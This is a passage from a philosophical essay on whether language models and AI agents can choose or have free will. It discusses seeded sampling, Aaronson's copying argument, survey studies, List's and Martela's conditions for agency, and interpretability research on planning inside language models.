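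Suppose someone asks a model whether it would recommend tea or coffee. The model gives "tea" a probability of 0.6 and "coffee" 0.4, and writes "tea" if a random number between 0 and 1 is below 0.6. If the seed produces 0.31, the model writes "tea", and it will do so every time anyone repeats the question with the same seed and the same weights (the numbers the model learned in training). According to the argument, the model could only have given this answer, and so never chose it. A person who has just raised her hand, by contrast, feels that she might have kept it down if the universe had run again from the same point.

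The comparison is fair only if we hold the same things fixed for both. Suppose random events in the woman's brain affect what she does.

| What stays the same in the rerun | The language model | The woman |
|---|---|---|
| The situation and the system's state, but not the random events | The result can change | The result can change |
| The situation, the system's state and the random events | The result stays the same | The result stays the same |

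Reusing the seed fixes the model's random numbers in advance. If physics fully explains what people do, fixing the random events in the woman's brain would also make her raise her hand again. Her feeling that she could have kept it down is not evidence about such a rerun, because nobody has experienced one. The argument therefore needs the further claim that physics does not fully explain what people do, which is the claim it seemed to support.

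An engineer could replace the formula with a physical random source, such as a detector that counts decaying atoms. Nobody could then repeat the answer just by entering the same seed, but the model would calculate the same probabilities and recommend tea equally often. Aaronson imagines the reverse change, in which a robot that gets its random numbers from decaying atoms is given pseudorandom ones instead. He finds it hard to believe that this would take away the robot's free will.

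The engineer could also keep a log of the detector's readings. She could then rerun the program and get the same answer, unless she burned the log. But burning the log later surely wouldn't affect whether the program chose its original answer.

Repetition does not seem to rule out choice in people either. Suppose a man cannot form new memories. A nurse offers him tea or coffee each morning, and he always asks for tea and gives the same reason in the same words. She has no reason to think that he isn't choosing. We should expect this consistency if he has the same preferences each morning and no memory of the day before.

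### Aaronson's proposal about copying

There is still a practical difference, because people can rerun a program but not a person. In his 2024 talk *The Problem of Human Specialness in the Age of AI*, Aaronson says that AI is "rewindable and repeatable and reproducible", at least as people use it now. He thinks it therefore never really commits to anything. If a program writes a poem, the user can press a button and get another that is about as good.

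He admits that this is unfair to AI, and it seems to be mostly about how people use the programs. A program that decides when to fire a space probe's only rocket gets one attempt. A novelist who writes thirty versions of an opening paragraph makes choices in all of them, even if she never commits to one.

Aaronson proposes, more ambitiously, that physics may prevent anyone from copying a person. He distinguishes uncertainty with agreed probabilities, such as the roughly 50% chance that the last digit of a stock index will be even three weeks from now, from uncertainty that nobody can reliably quantify, such as whether humans will make contact with an extraterrestrial civilisation in the next 500 years. The second kind is called Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. Aaronson agrees that ordinary quantum randomness cannot provide freedom, because physicists can calculate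 its probabilities exactly, but he thinks Knightian uncertainty might be a necessary condition for free will.

His proposal about the brain has several steps:

1. According to the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, no physical procedure can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Measuring the state reveals only part of the information in it and generally destroys the original.
2. Some particles may have been in unknown quantum states since shortly after the Big Bang.
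3. When such particles enter a brain, they may affect whether a nerve cell fires, and the effect may grow until it changes what the person does.
4. If so, nobody could learn enough about a living person to calculate even the correct *probabilities* of her future choices without changing who she is.
5. An ordinary digital program has no such protection, because anyone with access to its code and memory can copy them exactly.

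Aaronson acknowledges that steps 2 and 3 are speculative. He claims only that the picture is sensible and that experiments could refute it. Thinking may instead depend only on the brain's nerve cells and their connections, with quantum effects below that level amounting to noise. A scanner could then copy the cells and connections, and the no-cloning theorem would be irrelevant. Nobody yet knows which account is correct.

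If Aaronson's picture is correct, there is a real physical difference between people and present computers, but it is harder to see why that difference matters for choice. Aaronson is probably right that a person who opened a sealed envelope after each of his decisions, and always found a correct prediction inside, would come to think of himself very differently. But Aaronson also argues that a perfect predictor would be impossible to tell apart from a second copy of the person. In that case, the person could still regard his own thoughts as the source of the decision, as Krumm and Müller suggested about John Smith's omelette.

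Vanessa Kosoy made a related objection in a comment on Aaronson's *My podcast with Dan Faggella*. When she decides what to do, she wrote, she uses what she knows to find the plan that best serves her goals. Because she acts for reasons, she is largely predictable. Scientific American's *Free Will and Quantum Clones* also questions whether a contest between a person and a predicting machine tests free will, and notes the irony that the no-cloning theorem derives from the deterministic part of quantum mechanics.

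Aaronson describes what he considers the most serious objection to his own picture. A deterministic computer runs a program that can hold long conversations without anyone suspecting that it isn't human. Across the room, a gerbil runs around in a box. Sensors record its movements, and the program uses them to break ties between options that seem about equally good. If the gerbil's movements are uncertain in Knight's sense, the program's answers are too. The program would then seem to gain a capacity for freedom from an animal that knows nothing about the conversation, and to lose it when someone disconnects the sensors.

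Aaronson replies that the gerbil can be separated from the program. An engineer could replace it with another gerbil or a random number generator, and the same program would still be running. In a brain, the source of uncertainty may be so mixed up with the thinking that nobody could replace one without altering the other. This difference explains why the gerbil should count as part of the program's surroundings, but not why noise would contribute to choosing when it is inside the thinking process if it contributes nothing from outside.

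The reply also implies that some machines could be like people in this respect. Aaronson mentions a suggestion by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of modern neural network research, that engineers should build powerful AI only on noisy analogue hardware. A mind running on such hardware might be as hard to copy as a brain. Aaronson's proposal therefore separates things that can be copied from things that can't, and machines could belong to either group.

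Copying seems more relevant to when it would be wrong to destroy a mind, which Aaronson also discusses. He thinks that deleting a simulated brain would be at worst like damaging property if other copies existed, but that deleting the last copy would be like murder. We can accept this because losing something irreplaceable is worse. But we can't tell from the existence of a backup whether the simulated person chose what they did.

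### Accepting both premises

A critic can accept that people are mechanisms that choose and still say that machines lack something people have. The parity argument does not refute this position, since it only requires the critic to name the difference. That difference could be judgement, the power to break ties by creating reasons, or having goals of one's own. Each possibility needs its own evidence about people and about particular machines.

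Consciousness is another candidate, but it could matter in more than one way. Nahmias and colleagues observe that philosophers and scientists usually connect it to free will through some other ability, such as reasoning. If consciousness matters only because people need it to reason, a robot that could reason without it would lack nothing essential.

"Conscious" also has two meanings in this debate. Information is "access conscious" if a system can use it widely, in reasoning, planning and speech. "Phenomenal" consciousness is the felt quality of an experience, such as the hurt in a pain. The Blums' broadcasts are an attempt to build something like access consciousness. If that is all choosing requires, the critic has described an engineering problem. A critic who means felt experience has a more lasting objection, because there is no agreed way to tell whether a machine feels anything.

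Yet it isn't obvious what felt experience adds to choosing. Nahmias and colleagues suggest that it matters because free and responsible agents must care about things. They build on the philosopher Peter Strawson, who tied responsibility to emotions such as resentment, gratitude and guilt. A robot that felt nothing could not feel guilty about stealing a wallet, and the victim might see no point in resenting it.

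This plausibly explains why people hesitate to blame such a robot, but it is less convincing as a reason to deny that the robot can choose. A woman whose illness has left her feeling almost nothing may still compare two treatments and pick the one with fewer side effects. Most people would say that she chose it, though they might add that she still has some feelings. A critic who relies on emotion should explain whether it is required for choice or only for responsibility.

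### What ordinary people require

Critics often present their view as common sense, so it is worth knowing what people without a theory think. Monroe, Dillon and Malle carried out two experiments to find out whether people think of free will as coming from a soul or from a mental capacity for independent, intentional choice. According to Brown University (2014), the first experiment had 197 volunteers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. Each volunteer read about one of five characters:

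- a normal human
- a human who could not use his thoughts to control his actions
- a cyborg with a human brain in a mechanical body
- an artificial intelligence in a human body
- an advanced robot

The volunteers then considered seven transgressions by that character, some more serious than others. The design is useful because it varies more than whether the character is a human or a machine. The cyborg has a human brain and a machine body, and one of the humans lacks control over what he does.

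Monroe, Brady and Malle (2016) draw on this study to explain why experiments that try to change people's belief in free will have little or no effect on their moral judgements. They suggest that people judging an immoral act consider whether the agent has the capacity to choose, rather than consulting a general belief in free will. This supports the idea that choice matters to blame, but it doesn't settle whether a robot has that capacity. Someone who is sure that robots lack it will excuse the robot.

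Nahmias and colleagues describe a study in which Joshua Shepherd (2015) tested whether consciousness affects judgments of freedom and responsibility. He asked participants to imagine humanoid robots that look, talk and act just like people. Some participants read that the robots feel pain, experience emotions, see colours and consciously deliberate, while others read that they do none of these things. A robot called Sal finds a wallet and either steals or returns it, depending on the version. In both cases, participants who read about conscious robots tended to judge Sal free and responsible, while those who read about robots without consciousness tended not to.

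Sal was a robot in every version, so these participants did not treat being a machine as enough to rule out freedom. On this point they agreed with the parity argument's conclusion. But Shepherd's descriptions changed four things at once, including conscious deliberation, so we cannot tell from his result which of them mattered.

Nahmias and colleagues designed their studies partly to separate such features. They report that when people consider whether an agent is free and responsible, its capacity to feel emotions seems to matter more to them than its capacity for conscious sensations, or even for deliberation or reasoning. They call these findings initial. If later studies confirm them, philosophers' usual focus on deliberation does not match what most people look for. The question concerned freedom and responsibility together, so people may have been thinking mainly about blame.

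A smaller study suggests that people do not regard an existing kind of machine, the autonomous vehicle, as free. In *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, Astobiza (2023) asked a convenience sample of 25 people in Spain about both a machine and a human. In the machine version, John sits in his autonomous vehicle without touching the steering wheel, and participants were asked whether the vehicle acted freely. In the human version, he is touching the wheel, and they were asked whether John acted freely. They could answer only yes or no. Participants attributed free will more consistently to the human, a difference Astobiza reports as significant at *p* < 0.002.

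That figure means that so large a difference would be unlikely if people judged the two alike. But the 25 volunteers may not be representative of the Spanish public, let alone of everyone else. The question also contrasts a man with a car, and people might answer differently about a machine that could explain its decisions. The answers don't show whether those who said no were thinking of determinism, feelings or the fact that a car goes where its passenger tells it to.

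*A Naturalistic Vision of Free Will* (2014) reports a study in which most people said that free will is consistent with all of a person's decisions being perfectly predictable from earlier brain activity. Rose (2015), however, cites several studies which suggest that people do not think earlier events determine human choices. These findings could both be right, since someone may believe that choices are undetermined and still say, when asked to imagine otherwise, that a perfectly predictable person would be free. Some philosophers also suspect that people who reject free will in a deterministic world mistakenly take determinism to mean that a person's thoughts make no difference to what she does.

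Findings like these can help settle what people mean by "choice". If most people would count a conscious robot or a predictable person as free, critics can't claim that the ordinary meaning of the word excludes every machine or every determined action. They would have to argue that the ordinary meaning is too weak.

But surveys cannot show whether van Inwagen's premises are true, or whether people have the powers they believe they have. Shepherd told some of his participants that Sal was conscious, so their answers concern what would follow if that were true. To find out whether an actual robot feels emotions or compares its options, researchers would have to study the robot.

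## Whether present AI systems choose

List proposes a test for free will that someone could apply to an actual robot or program. A system has free will, in what he considers the practically useful sense, if it is an intentional agent, it has alternative possibilities to choose from, and its own intentional states (its beliefs, goals and intentions) control what it does. A judge deciding whether someone signed a contract freely applies much the same test. She asks whether the signer was drunk or acting under compulsion, without requiring him to have broken the laws of nature or shaped his own character from birth.

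### The three conditions

List defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a state to be achieved or a ranking of such states. It is debatable whether language models have either. A model may give inconsistent answers to different users, which suggests that it has no stable internal state that functions as a belief. But he cites an argument by Levinstein and Herrmann that accurate beliefs may help a model predict text, so training it only to predict text could produce them. He also cites Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), who found individual units in language models that reliably encode locations and dates. This is some evidence of beliefs but weaker evidence of desires, because encoding locations and dates doesn't require representing a state as one to be achieved or ranking such states.

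For the second condition, List extends to machines his argument that the sciences of human behaviour treat people as choosing among options. If we can best explain an AI system's behaviour by supposing that it evaluates several options and picks one on that basis, we have to credit it with options too, at least at the level of agents rather than physics. He adds that good explanations often contrast what happened with something else. Investigators may ask why a self-driving car drove through a junction instead of stopping. But an engineer can also ask why a bridge collapsed instead of standing, and nobody thinks the bridge had options. The second condition therefore depends mostly on whether we have to mention an evaluation to explain what the system did.

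The third condition concerns causal control. When a committee member intends to vote yes and raises her arm, her intention is what List calls a difference-making cause of the movement if two counterfactuals are true:

1. If she did not have the intention, she would not raise her arm.
2. If she had the intention in other similar circumstances, she would also raise her arm.

A knee reflex fails this test because the leg would kick regardless of what she intended. The exact physical state of her brain also seems to fail it. If one nerve cell had been in a slightly different state, she would still have raised her arm, so the first counterfactual, that she would not have raised it without that exact brain state, is false. List concludes that such states are too fine-grained to explain what controls an action.

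An engineer could run a similar test on a machine. Suppose a travel assistant built on a language model books a train to York and reports that it compared the train with the bus and found the train quicker. The engineer then changes the timetable the assistant sees so that the bus is quicker. If the assistant now books the bus, and on other days books the train whenever the train is quicker, its estimate of the journey times probably controls the booking. If it books the train whatever the timetable contains, the comparison did not affect the booking.

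### When an explanation is good enough

List decides whether a system meets the conditions by asking whether the best explanation of its behaviour treats it as an agent that chooses between alternatives and controls its actions. Daniel Dennett held that a system is an intentional system *by definition* if this kind of explanation is useful enough for predicting it. List also offers a more cautious version, in which a good explanation is evidence of a real capacity, just as a driving licence is evidence of the ability to drive but isn't the ability itself.

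His rule excludes thermostats. One can say that a thermostat turns on the heating because it believes the room is too cold, but a mechanical explanation is just as good and simpler.

More surprisingly, List also excludes the chess computer. He describes it as a system whose states are the possible positions on the board, with a rule that takes each position to exactly one next position. He thinks this description explains the moves as well as one that mentions choice. In a note, he acknowledges the possible objection that the rule still depends on the program's scores. The objection seems strong, because nobody could state the rule for a good chess program without either mentioning the scores or listing an astronomical number of positions. List also says that a system may count as a chooser if it is so complex that other explanations are practically infeasible, and a good chess program probably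 meets that standard.

### What does the choosing

It seems odd that a phone could acquire free will when its owner installs an app. List's answer is that free will would belong to the whole AI system that the phone runs, as an agent, and not to the phone as a physical device. In the same way, free will belongs to a person and not to her brain as an organ.

His answer is useful for systems built on language models. Two companies could build travel assistants on the same model, one instructed to save money and the other to save time, and the assistants could book different trains from the same timetable. Each assistant includes the model, its instructions, memory and access to a booking site. If anything chooses the train, it is probably the assistant and not the model by itself.

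Many of these systems do nothing until somebody gives them a task. List compares them to hibernating animals, whose agency is dormant for part of the year. He claims only that a system has free will while it is making choices. He also imagines a military drone that has a long-term task of monitoring a coastline and responds to threats nobody defined in advance. He thinks such a system could take initiative.

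### Voyager and an imaginary drone

The Finnish philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela applied these conditions to two cases in a 2025 paper in the journal AI and Ethics. The first is Voyager, an agent that uses a language model to play Minecraft, a computer game about gathering materials and building things. The second is Spitenik, a fictional assassin drone with the cognitive functions of today's uncrewed aircraft. In his abstract, reproduced in Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, Martela argues that the only viable way to explain how either behaves is to suppose that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions.

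Martela calls this "functional" free will. He does not claim that either system is conscious, or that its intentions alter physical chains of causes.

Aalto University's *AI meets the conditions for having free will* presents that conclusion as something Martela's study "finds", but the abstract describes a philosophical argument from two examples and mentions no experiment. One example, the drone Spitenik, is fictitious, so it can illustrate what the conditions imply about such a drone but cannot be evidence that any existing drone meets them. Martela thinks the conclusion applies broadly to current agents built on language models, though The Debrief reports that he looked at only these two examples.

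Voyager is the better example. Martela describes such agents as combining a language model with units for memory, planning and execution, so that the system sets itself goals, breaks them into plans and revises its tactics based on the results. Suppose an agent's log contains the goal of making a pickaxe, a list of missing materials and a plan to fetch wood, and the agent then walks to a forest. An engineer can use the log to explain the walk without taking a view on free will, but she still refers to a goal and a plan, which supports Martela's claim that these are hard to leave out of an explanation. She could also test whether the walk depends on the plan by deleting the plan and seeing whether the agent still goes to the forest.

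### A system that only imitates planning

List's test can disagree with McCarthy's, which looks for a comparison of options in the system's structure.

Suppose engineers replaced the travel assistant with an enormous table that stored its response, including the written comparison, to every request and timetable it could receive. The table would pass the engineer's test, because changing the timetable would lead to a different row. But like a table of chess moves, it would not compare anything, so by McCarthy's standard it would not choose.

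The result of the explanatory test depends on which version we use. On Dennett's definition, the system would be an intentional system, because customers would still predict the bookings best by supposing that it wanted to save time. On the cautious version, an engineer who opened the machine and found the table would have strong evidence against that explanation. She could better explain the bookings by saying that the original assistant had made the comparisons and the table only repeats its answers.

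| System | List's explanatory test | McCarthy's structural test |
|---|---|---|
| Thermostat | Does not choose | Does not choose |
| Chess program that searches | Does not choose, in List's opinion | Chooses, in a simple way |
| Enormous table of recorded bookings | Chooses, on Dennett's definition; probably not, on the cautious version | Does not choose |
| Assistant whose comparison controls its booking | Chooses, if no simpler explanation is as good | Chooses |

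*Interrogating artificial agency* recommends considering both architecture and behaviour when judging whether a system is an agent, and discusses ChatGPT as an example. That seems sensible, since behaviour alone would not distinguish the assistant from the table.

### Planning inside language models

A language model may plan without writing its plan down. To find out whether it does, researchers study its activations, which are the numbers it computes as it processes text. They also alter some of these numbers to see how the output changes.

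Researchers at Anthropic studied how its model Claude 3.5 Haiku completes a rhyming couplet. Given a first line about a man who saw a carrot "and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "starving rabbit". The researchers found that features (patterns in the model's activations that correspond to concepts) for "rabbit" and another possible ending, "habit", were active before the second line began. They had guessed instead that the model wrote word by word without much forethought. Suppressing the "rabbit" feature changed both the rhyme and the words leading up to it. When they inserted a feature for "rabbit" or "green" into 25 poems, the model ended its line with the inserted word 70% of the time. But they found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

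Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that only interventions like these can establish planning. An observer could predict many future outputs of a program that writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, but the program has no need to plan. They therefore require an internal representation of a later word or concept that has two effects:

- It causes the model to produce that word or concept later, which they call forward planning.
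- It causes the model to write earlier words that prepare for it, which they call backward planning.

In their simplest test, a model continues the sentence "Someone who handles financial records is". The correct next word is "an" because the noun that follows is "accountant". They tested five Qwen-3 models, ranging from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters. The two smallest always wrote "a". The largest wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, and features for the planned noun were active before it wrote the article.

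Hanna and Ameisen then switched these features off where a model had succeeded, and multiplied them by five where it had failed. Where "an" was correct, switching them off made it less likely, and multiplying them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect where the right word was "a", which the models tend to write anyway.

Most of the "accountant" feature's effect on "an" seems to pass through intermediate features that represent the choice of article, rather than coming directly from how often the two words appear together. When Hanna and Ameisen boosted the planning features while holding the model's other features fixed, the effect became much weaker. They found similar planning in sentences about how many dogs were left, where a model has to compute that the answer is 1 before it can write "is" instead of "are".

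The results for couplets were less impressive. Hanna and Ameisen collected 985 first lines, suppressed the features for each line's rhyming sound and boosted those for a different sound. The larger models showed forward planning, ending the second line on the new sound up to about 40% of the time, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% for the largest. There was little sign of backward planning, because the words in the middle of the new line did not make the new rhyme any easier to reach than the original words did. However, a few features seemed to prepare for short phrases such as "in the night".

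Other researchers disagree about how common such planning is. *What's the plan?* (2026) tested 23 openly available models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters. Adding a steering vector, a fixed pattern of numbers, to the activations at the end of a line changed both the next rhyme and the words before it. The paper calls implicit planning "a universal mechanism". In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui studied three families of models and in all of them could read information about the coming rhyme from the activations at the line break. But when they replaced activations to test which models used this information, they found that only Gemma-3-27B did.

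*What's the plan?* also counts planning as successful only if the intermediate words make the goal more likely, so the dispute is not simply about what "planning" means. Part of the disagreement may arise because the researchers intervene in different ways.

How far ahead models plan is also uncertain. *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* (2026) measured how well two models' activations predicted later output in a task of generating random samples. The predictions were drastically worse for output further ahead, though they improved as more samples accumulated in the text. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, this is evidence that the activations contain information about later output, but not that the models use it.

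Even backward planning is not enough for choosing. A model that writes "an" to prepare for "accountant" has a target, but Drescher's definition also requires comparing that target with other options, which the model need not have done. The carrot couplet comes closer because two candidate endings were active at once, but the experiment does not show that the model predicted how each line would turn out and preferred one of them. The open models in these studies are small compared with the largest commercial ones, and Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size, so larger models may well do more.

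Many current systems also write out their reasoning before they act. This text becomes part of the model's input and can affect what it does next, unlike an explanation given afterward. When the Anthropic researchers asked Claude how it had just added 36 and 59, it described carrying the one, although its activations indicated that it had worked out the approximate total and the last digit separately. A critic may cite such errors as evidence that written reasoning only imitates deliberation, but Claude gave that account after answering. Suppose the travel assistant writes down estimated times for the train and the bus before booking, and an engineer finds that swapping the two numbers changes the booking. The booking then depends on the comparison, and the assistant meets Drescher's definition whether or not the model plans ahead within each sentence.

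### Revisable goals

*The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List by two philosophers at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran, accepts his conditions as necessary but denies that they are sufficient. It distinguishes three levels:

- A system has functional autonomy if it flexibly pursues fixed ends without human intervention from moment to moment. Autonomous vehicles and language models doing routine tasks are examples.
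- A system has strong free will if it can also revise its ultimate goals on the basis of values.
- A system is morally responsible if it is also sensitive to norms and can reflect on reasons, so that people can properly praise or blame it.

The critique places all present AI systems at the first level. It argues that a system must care about values to revise its goals on the basis of them, and that caring requires felt experience and emotions such as guilt and pride, which current systems lack. It also draws on the philosopher Robert Kane's view that a free agent must be the ultimate source of its own ends, and argues that a system given its goal by a developer does not meet this condition.

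List's paper does not discuss this critique, but its arguments suggest a likely reply. On the source of goals, List argues that free will would be impossible for people too if it required control over everything that shaped their personalities and preferences. On consciousness, he holds that an observer can describe choosing from outside, whereas experience exists only from the subject's own point of view. He therefore thinks that a being could in principle choose without feeling anything, even if most or all known choosers are conscious. He could add that surveys in which people attribute freedom only to robots with feelings reflect the everyday concept, whereas he has deliberately defined a thinner one.

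He would probably also reject the critique's claim that he treats high-level descriptions as convenient summaries with no causal power. His third condition requires high-level states to be the causes that make the difference to an action.

The ability to revise one's goals is what set Mele's Ernie apart from a chess program, but it seems too much to require for choosing. A man who has never questioned his wish to be comfortable still chooses between two armchairs. The critique describes functional autonomy as the ability "to choose and adapt", so it disagrees with List mainly about what should be called free will. If a machine revised its goals in light of one another, the critics would have to explain why that requires feeling, or why it doesn't count as revising them on the basis of values.

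### Choosing and being responsible

The critics worry about what they call algorithmic responsibility evasion, in which developers excuse themselves by saying "the system decided, not us". Martela does expect some responsibility to shift. Neuroscience News reports that he thinks it may move from the developer to the AI agent, though he says that free will is not sufficient for responsibility.

List separates free will from responsibility more firmly. He treats free will as a descriptive notion that helps explain behaviour, and responsibility as a normative one. Responsibility requires moral agency, including a capacity to think about right and wrong, which animals arguably lack even if they choose. An AI system could likewise choose without being responsible.

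The excuse fails in any case, because one agent's choice doesn't remove another's responsibility. If a man lets a bad-tempered dog off its lead in a playground and it bites a child, he is to blame even if the dog could have run after a ball instead. A company that releases a travel assistant without testing it may likewise be responsible for the bookings it makes, whether or not the assistant chose them. But even if the assistant chose nothing, the company isn't necessarily to blame, since it may have tested the assistant carefully and had no way to foresee the harm.
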